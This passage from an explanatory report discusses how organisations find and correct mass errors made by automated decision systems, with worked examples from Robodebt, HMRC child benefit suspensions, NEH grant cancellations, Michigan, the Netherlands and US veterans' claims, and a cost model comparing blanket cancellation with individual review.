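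An explanation of the model covers only part of this. A model may work as its engineers intended while the organisation uses it for the wrong purpose or on people it doesn't suit. Cobbe and colleagues add that explanations often leave it to the affected person to understand and challenge the system. They also describe "unwitting opacity", where information is missing because nobody thought to record it. Keeping too many records can also be a problem if reviewers can't find the relevant ones.

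The paper proposes a framework and doesn't test whether better records lead to more corrections. The reopening rules give practical reasons for keeping some of them:

- Original documents: if the lender stores only the income that its software read, the file contains no visible error.
- The refusal letter and its date: the American periods run from the notice, and the wording shows whether the applicant could have spotted the fault.
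- The date on which staff learned of a mistake: the German one-year limit for reclaiming money depends on it.
- What a human reviewer saw, changed and had the power to change: without this, a company can't easily show that a decision was not fully automated.

Organisations also have to decide how long to keep these records. In the United States some errors can be corrected at any time, and in Germany back payments can cover almost five years, but the EU's AI Act will require many users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for only six months. Keeping everything indefinitely would be risky, because the files contain details of people's incomes, illnesses and debts. Organisations can reduce the risk by restricting access to old files and deleting what no reviewer would need.

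Missing records usually disadvantage the person who asks for a correction. A veteran who must prove a clear error from the 1977 record can't do so if the relevant page is missing. It would be fairer for the organisation to bear that disadvantage if it controlled the records and deleted them while people could still use them to reopen a decision.

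## Correcting thousands of decisions at once

When one fault has affected thousands of people, an organisation can't rely on each of them to appeal. It has to search its own files and correct the decisions as a group.

### The steps of a bulk correction

The work has six parts, though they can overlap.

1. Stop new harm. The lender stops using the program that misreads incomes. An agency that has demanded money should also stop collecting it, because every further deduction adds to what it may have to repay.
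2. Find the affected cases. The search has to cover everyone the fault could have reached. For the lender this includes approved applicants, since a misread income may have led to a smaller loan or a higher interest rate.
3. Choose between deciding each case again and cancelling all the decisions.
4. Repay what people lost, including any fees and interest that the organisation charged them.
5. Undo the knock-on effects. A false debt may have gone to a collection company, damaged a credit record or reduced another benefit. If an agency trains its next fraud model on old fraud findings, it also has to remove the false ones from the data.
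6. Notify people. The letter should explain what went wrong, what the organisation has changed and how to object, so that people can spot a correction that is itself wrong.

### Running old cases again

The quickest way to search thousands of files is to run the old cases through the corrected system and list those whose result changes. These cases are only candidates for correction, because a result can also change for reasons other than the fix.

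Suppose the lender runs its 3,000 refused applications through its current software, and 450 pass. Since the refusals, it has also retrained its model and raised its risk limit. It therefore runs the applications again with the old model and limit, changing only the program that reads incomes, and 220 pass. The other 230 passed in the first run only because of the new model or limit, so their passing doesn't show that the original refusals were errors.

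Staff then compare the 220 incomes with the applicants' tax returns. In 200 cases the old program's figure was too low. In the other 20 it was right, and the new program misread the form. At half an hour per file, this check takes 110 hours, whereas checking all 3,000 refusals would take 1,500.

If the lender uses a language model to read documents, some results will also change by chance. If 1% of results differ between two runs of the same version, the results for about 30 of the 3,000 applications will change even without a correction.

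An unchanged result doesn't prove that a refusal was right either, because both programs may misread the same handwritten form. The lender can check a random sample of the 2,780 applications that still fail. If staff examine 150 and find no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/150, or 2%, so up to about 56 wrong refusals could remain.

A re-run is also useless if the files lack the fact the decision depends on. This was the central problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme.

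### Robodebt

Australia pays its main working-age benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the earnings people had reported with the totals employers had given the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips or similar evidence, the system spread the total evenly over the period of employment in the tax record, often a whole year, and calculated a debt.

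In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 earned each fortnight doesn't reduce it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A person is out of work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$6,500. The person then stops claiming, takes a job at A$2,000 a fortnight and earns A$26,000 in the rest of the year.

Averaging turns this into A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. On that basis, the benefit should have been

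500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

a fortnight, and the system demands the other A$450 back for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. The person owes nothing.

Another person earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims the benefit for 13 of those fortnights and reports no earnings. This person does owe A$5,850. Both people have the same yearly income, so the government can't use the tax record to tell them apart, however often it repeats the calculation.

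Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. From 2016 the government automated most of the process, and complaints rose sharply. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, so other people with similar debts couldn't learn of them. The government kept raising debts based on averages alone until November 2019, almost five years after the lawyers' warning. Later that month it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

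In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million. It cancelled debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, without working out who had been overpaid. According to the 2021 Federal Court judgment that approved a class-action settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

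The usual figure of about A$2.4 billion for refunds and settlements includes debts that people never paid. It is the sum of A$1.763 billion in claimed debts, A$112 million from the 2021 settlement, A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in September 2025, and up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs for the second settlement. The money for the people affected is about A$1.34 billion, which is the A$751 million collected from them plus the two settlements, before deducting the lawyers' share of the first settlement.

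Refunds could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

HMRC, the UK tax authority, discovered its mistake much faster. It had the Home Office match child benefit claimants against airline travel data to find parents who had moved abroad and were still receiving the benefit. The data was known to be flawed. It could include trips that people had booked and then cancelled, and it missed the return of people who flew out and came home by ferry.

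In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for signs that a claimant still had a job in the UK. This check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated, or 13%. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

For the first full rollout, in August 2025, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process because it had only temporary staff, who lacked the experience to do it. The National Audit Office reports that travellers to most European countries also received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and that the matching covered five years of travel instead of one. HMRC hadn't planned the longer period and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

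HMRC realised around mid-October that something was wrong, as more and more claimants phoned. Complaints about child benefit had not risen, so tracking them did not reveal the problem. HMRC kept opening enquiries until the end of the month. It opened 9,839 in the two weeks from 13 October, about 41% of the total, so stopping two weeks earlier would have spared thousands of eligible families an enquiry.

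HMRC then ran a simpler employment check on the open cases, automatically restored 5,327 payments and backdated them. Other claimants could confirm by phone that they were eligible, without sending documents. HMRC also apologised and offered compensation, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 to 51 people. It has no figures for the average time families waited for their payments to resume.

HMRC says it used no automated decision-making, because its staff decided whether to suspend each payment. But those staff could no longer use the employment check to spot misleading travel data.

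### Why the counts of wrongly suspended families differ

HMRC suspended 23,794 payments in the first rollout. The number it had confirmed as eligible grew as it closed cases. The second and third figures in the table come from applying the percentages in the National Audit Office's report to the April total.

| Count | Eligible claimants |
|---|---|
| Restored automatically by the employment check, mid-November 2025 | 5,327 |
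| All cases closed as eligible, mid-November 2025 | about 10,800 |
| All cases closed as eligible, end of December 2025 | about 13,200 |
| All cases closed as eligible, April 2026 | 14,156 |

The share of closed cases that were eligible also changed, from about 94% at the end of December, when HMRC had closed only about 900 cases as ineligible, to 61% by April. Eligible claimants proved their case quickly and ineligible ones took longer to confirm, so the first cases to close, like early loan defaults, were not typical of the rest.

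Counts also differ in which cases they include. The final 14,156 are 59% of all suspensions. Leaving out the 5,327 people whom the employment check cleared gives 8,829, or 37%. HMRC's published figures mostly count enquiries, which it opened in the pilot only after the employment check, and on that basis 61% of the pilot's cases were ineligible. To compare the pilot with the rollout, the National Audit Office added back the people whom the check had removed, and found that 54% of cases were ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout.

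The number of ineligible claimants isn't final either. It was 9,010 in April, but another 507 people whom HMRC had first judged ineligible had asked it to reconsider. Some eligible people may have lost the benefit because they never replied, and the phone calls may have let some ineligible people keep it. HMRC thinks the calls explain why it found a smaller share of ineligible claimants than in the pilot.

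Moving the employment check was therefore only part of the problem. The check cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 eligible claimants, but the other 8,829 had no employment record that could clear them. Even in the pilot, 1,411 of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC suspended, or 39%, turned out to be eligible. When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it began giving people a month to reply before suspending payments, which would have helped most of the eligible claimants. It also put the employment check back at the start and at first opened only 50 cases a week.

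### The US humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Judge McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House body, chose which grants to cancel.

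NEH staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects, which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of the DOGE employees then used ChatGPT to look for more such grants. He gave it a short description of each project and asked whether the project related "at all" to DEI, without defining DEI. The answers went into the lists of grants to cancel. The answer was yes for projects to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany and to preserve radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The acting head of the NEH tried to save some grants, but the DOGE employees overruled him.

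The grant holders sued within weeks. At first the government gave the court only 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and it handed over about 3,700 more. She ruled for the grant holders on 7 May 2026, 13 months after the cancellations.

She found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated freedom of speech, because the government withdrew grants on account of the views it saw in the projects.
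- They violated equal protection. According to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, the selection relied on characteristics such as race, religion and sex.
- DOGE had no legal authority to decide which grants to cancel.

None of these grounds depends on the use of AI. If the two employees had read every application and labelled each project correctly by hand, they would still have lacked authority and would still have cancelled grants because of the views expressed. The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that an agency may never use a language model to review grants.

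The method did matter as evidence. The government could not name any grant that the DOGE employee had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer, which suggests that nobody checked the answers properly. Because one process had produced all the cancellations, McMahon could also rule on them together. The government wanted the court to examine whether each project concerned DEI. She replied that many clearly didn't, but that this made no difference, because cancelling a grant on the basis of that label was unlawful whether or not the label was correct.

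McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations and write to everyone affected, but not to pay the money immediately. Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reports that the offers had begun by the end of June. According to NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), grant holders still had to return a form, which they could do until 30 November 2026 without asking for more time. If they didn't reply, NEH could close the grant, using the original termination date of 4 April 2025.

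Restoring a grant may not revive the project it funded. Some scholars had taken leave from teaching because the grant required it, and one lost a fellowship that depended on the NEH's money.

### Michigan, the Netherlands and US veterans' families

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of its methods, like Robodebt's, was to spread earnings from a three-month period evenly over the weeks. The state could demand the benefit back, plus a penalty of four times that amount.

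After lawsuits and complaints, the state's unemployment agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings, finishing in August 2017. It reversed about 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff were involved. Overall, it reversed about 70% and refunded roughly $21 million. The better-known reversal rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-made findings, so it doesn't apply to the whole system. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit, because the refunds hadn't covered losses such as those of people who had gone bankrupt.

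The Dutch government set aside €61 million and refunded every student its discriminatory checks had picked out. It did not review each case, because the agency had selected the students unlawfully.

In the United States, an automated system awards monthly payments to the families of veterans who died of a condition caused by their service. It can approve claims but not deny them, and it sends the rest to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors estimated that at least 8,000 of the approvals had a legal or procedural fault, mostly in how the decision or letter set out the evidence and findings. WHQR's headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), overstates the problem,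 because the auditors found that the evidence supported most of the approvals.

Payment errors were much rarer. The auditors found nine in the sample, which implies about 418 among all the approvals, with a 90% interval from 124 to 713. They cautiously reported "at least 2 percent", or at least 190 cases and $2.7 million in wrong payments, including some underpayments. WHQR describes a case in which the system paid a family more than $22,000 because the veteran had a service-related diagnosis of hypertension, although the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different disease.

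Since nobody appeals a wrongful approval, such faults can last for years. An analyst reported in April 2020 that decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, but the department closed the report that month without changing anything. Auditors found similar faults in decisions from autumn 2025.

None of the audit's three recommendations is for the department to search for the other wrong payments. The VA Office of Inspector General closed two of them in July 2026 but still lists the third, about making the automated decisions comply with the law, as open. The hypertension error would be fairly easy to search for, because the department could look for death certificates that mention pulmonary hypertension and have staff read those files. A lawyer whom WHQR interviewed thinks the department may try to end mistaken payments but is unlikely to reclaim past ones. Supplying the missing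 findings would not require a new decision about who is entitled to money, so the department could send corrected letters to all the families.

### Blanket cancellation or individual review

The six organisations learned very different amounts about how often they had been wrong.

| Case | Share of decisions found wrong | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Not established case by case | Cancelled and refunded all averaged debts |
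| UK child benefit | 59% of suspensions | Automatic check, then individual review |
| US humanities grants | All unlawful, whatever the project | Court cancelled all terminations |
| Michigan | 70% of fraud findings | Individual review |
| Dutch student grants | Not established case by case | Refunded everyone |
| US veterans' families | About 5% with payment errors | Changes for future decisions |

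Cancelling all the debts is quick and requires little from people the organisation has already wronged. In an individual review, they may have to provide old payslips or fill in another long form, and those who have moved, fallen ill or lost the documents may not reply. But cancellation also benefits people who did owe the money. Taxpayers bear that cost, and claimants who reported their income honestly may find it unfair.

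For demands for money, the choice partly depends on the error rate. Let w be the share of demands that are wrong, a the average amount and c the cost of a review. Let m be the share of wrong demands that survive a review, for instance because the person never replied. Cancelling everything gives up (1 − w)a per case in money that people really owe. A review costs c, and wrong demands that survive it take another wma from people who owe nothing. Cancelling everything therefore costs less when

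(1 − w)a < c + wma.

If the average demand is £2,000, a review costs £150 and 10% of wrong demands survive review, cancelling all the demands is cheaper than reviewing them when more than 84% are wrong. With these invented costs, Michigan would have cancelled the findings its computer made alone, 85% of which were wrong, and reviewed those involving staff, 44% of which were wrong. If 30% of wrong demands survive review, the break-even point falls to 71%. It also falls to 71% if 10% survive and the agency counts each pound wrongly taken from a claimant as three pounds of its own money.

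When an agency has to choose, it doesn't know w, the share of demands that are wrong, but it can estimate w by reviewing a random sample. If 170 of 200 sampled demands are wrong, the estimate is 85%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That estimate is too close to the break-even point to settle the choice, but an estimate of 44% would settle it.

The calculation assumes that a review can establish the truth and that the agency may lawfully enforce a correct demand. Robodebt failed the first condition where the government couldn't find out a person's fortnightly earnings. It had to cancel those debts, just as an agency must cancel demands that rest only on a fraud flag. The humanities grants failed the second condition because the reason for terminating them was unlawful. Cancelling every decision made for an unlawful reason doesn't prevent the agency from deciding again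 on lawful grounds. McMahon's order, for example, lets the NEH act against a particular grant for a lawful reason.

Individual review is much easier to justify when the original decision helped the person. If the veterans' department cancelled all 8,100 approvals to remove about 418 payment errors, it would take money from some 7,700 families whose payments were correct, and from families the system had underpaid.

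An organisation can also combine automatic correction with review, as HMRC did when it used employment records to restore 5,327 payments and reviewed the rest. The automatic part should only clear people, because a missing employment record doesn't show that someone has left the country. Payments should continue, and collection should stop, while people wait for a review. Michigan didn't finish its review until two years after the computer had stopped making findings.

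Blanket cancellation leaves the agency without an error rate, which it needs to build a better system. It can still estimate the rate by reviewing a random sample of the decisions after it has paid the refunds, as long as it promises that the results won't change anyone's payment.
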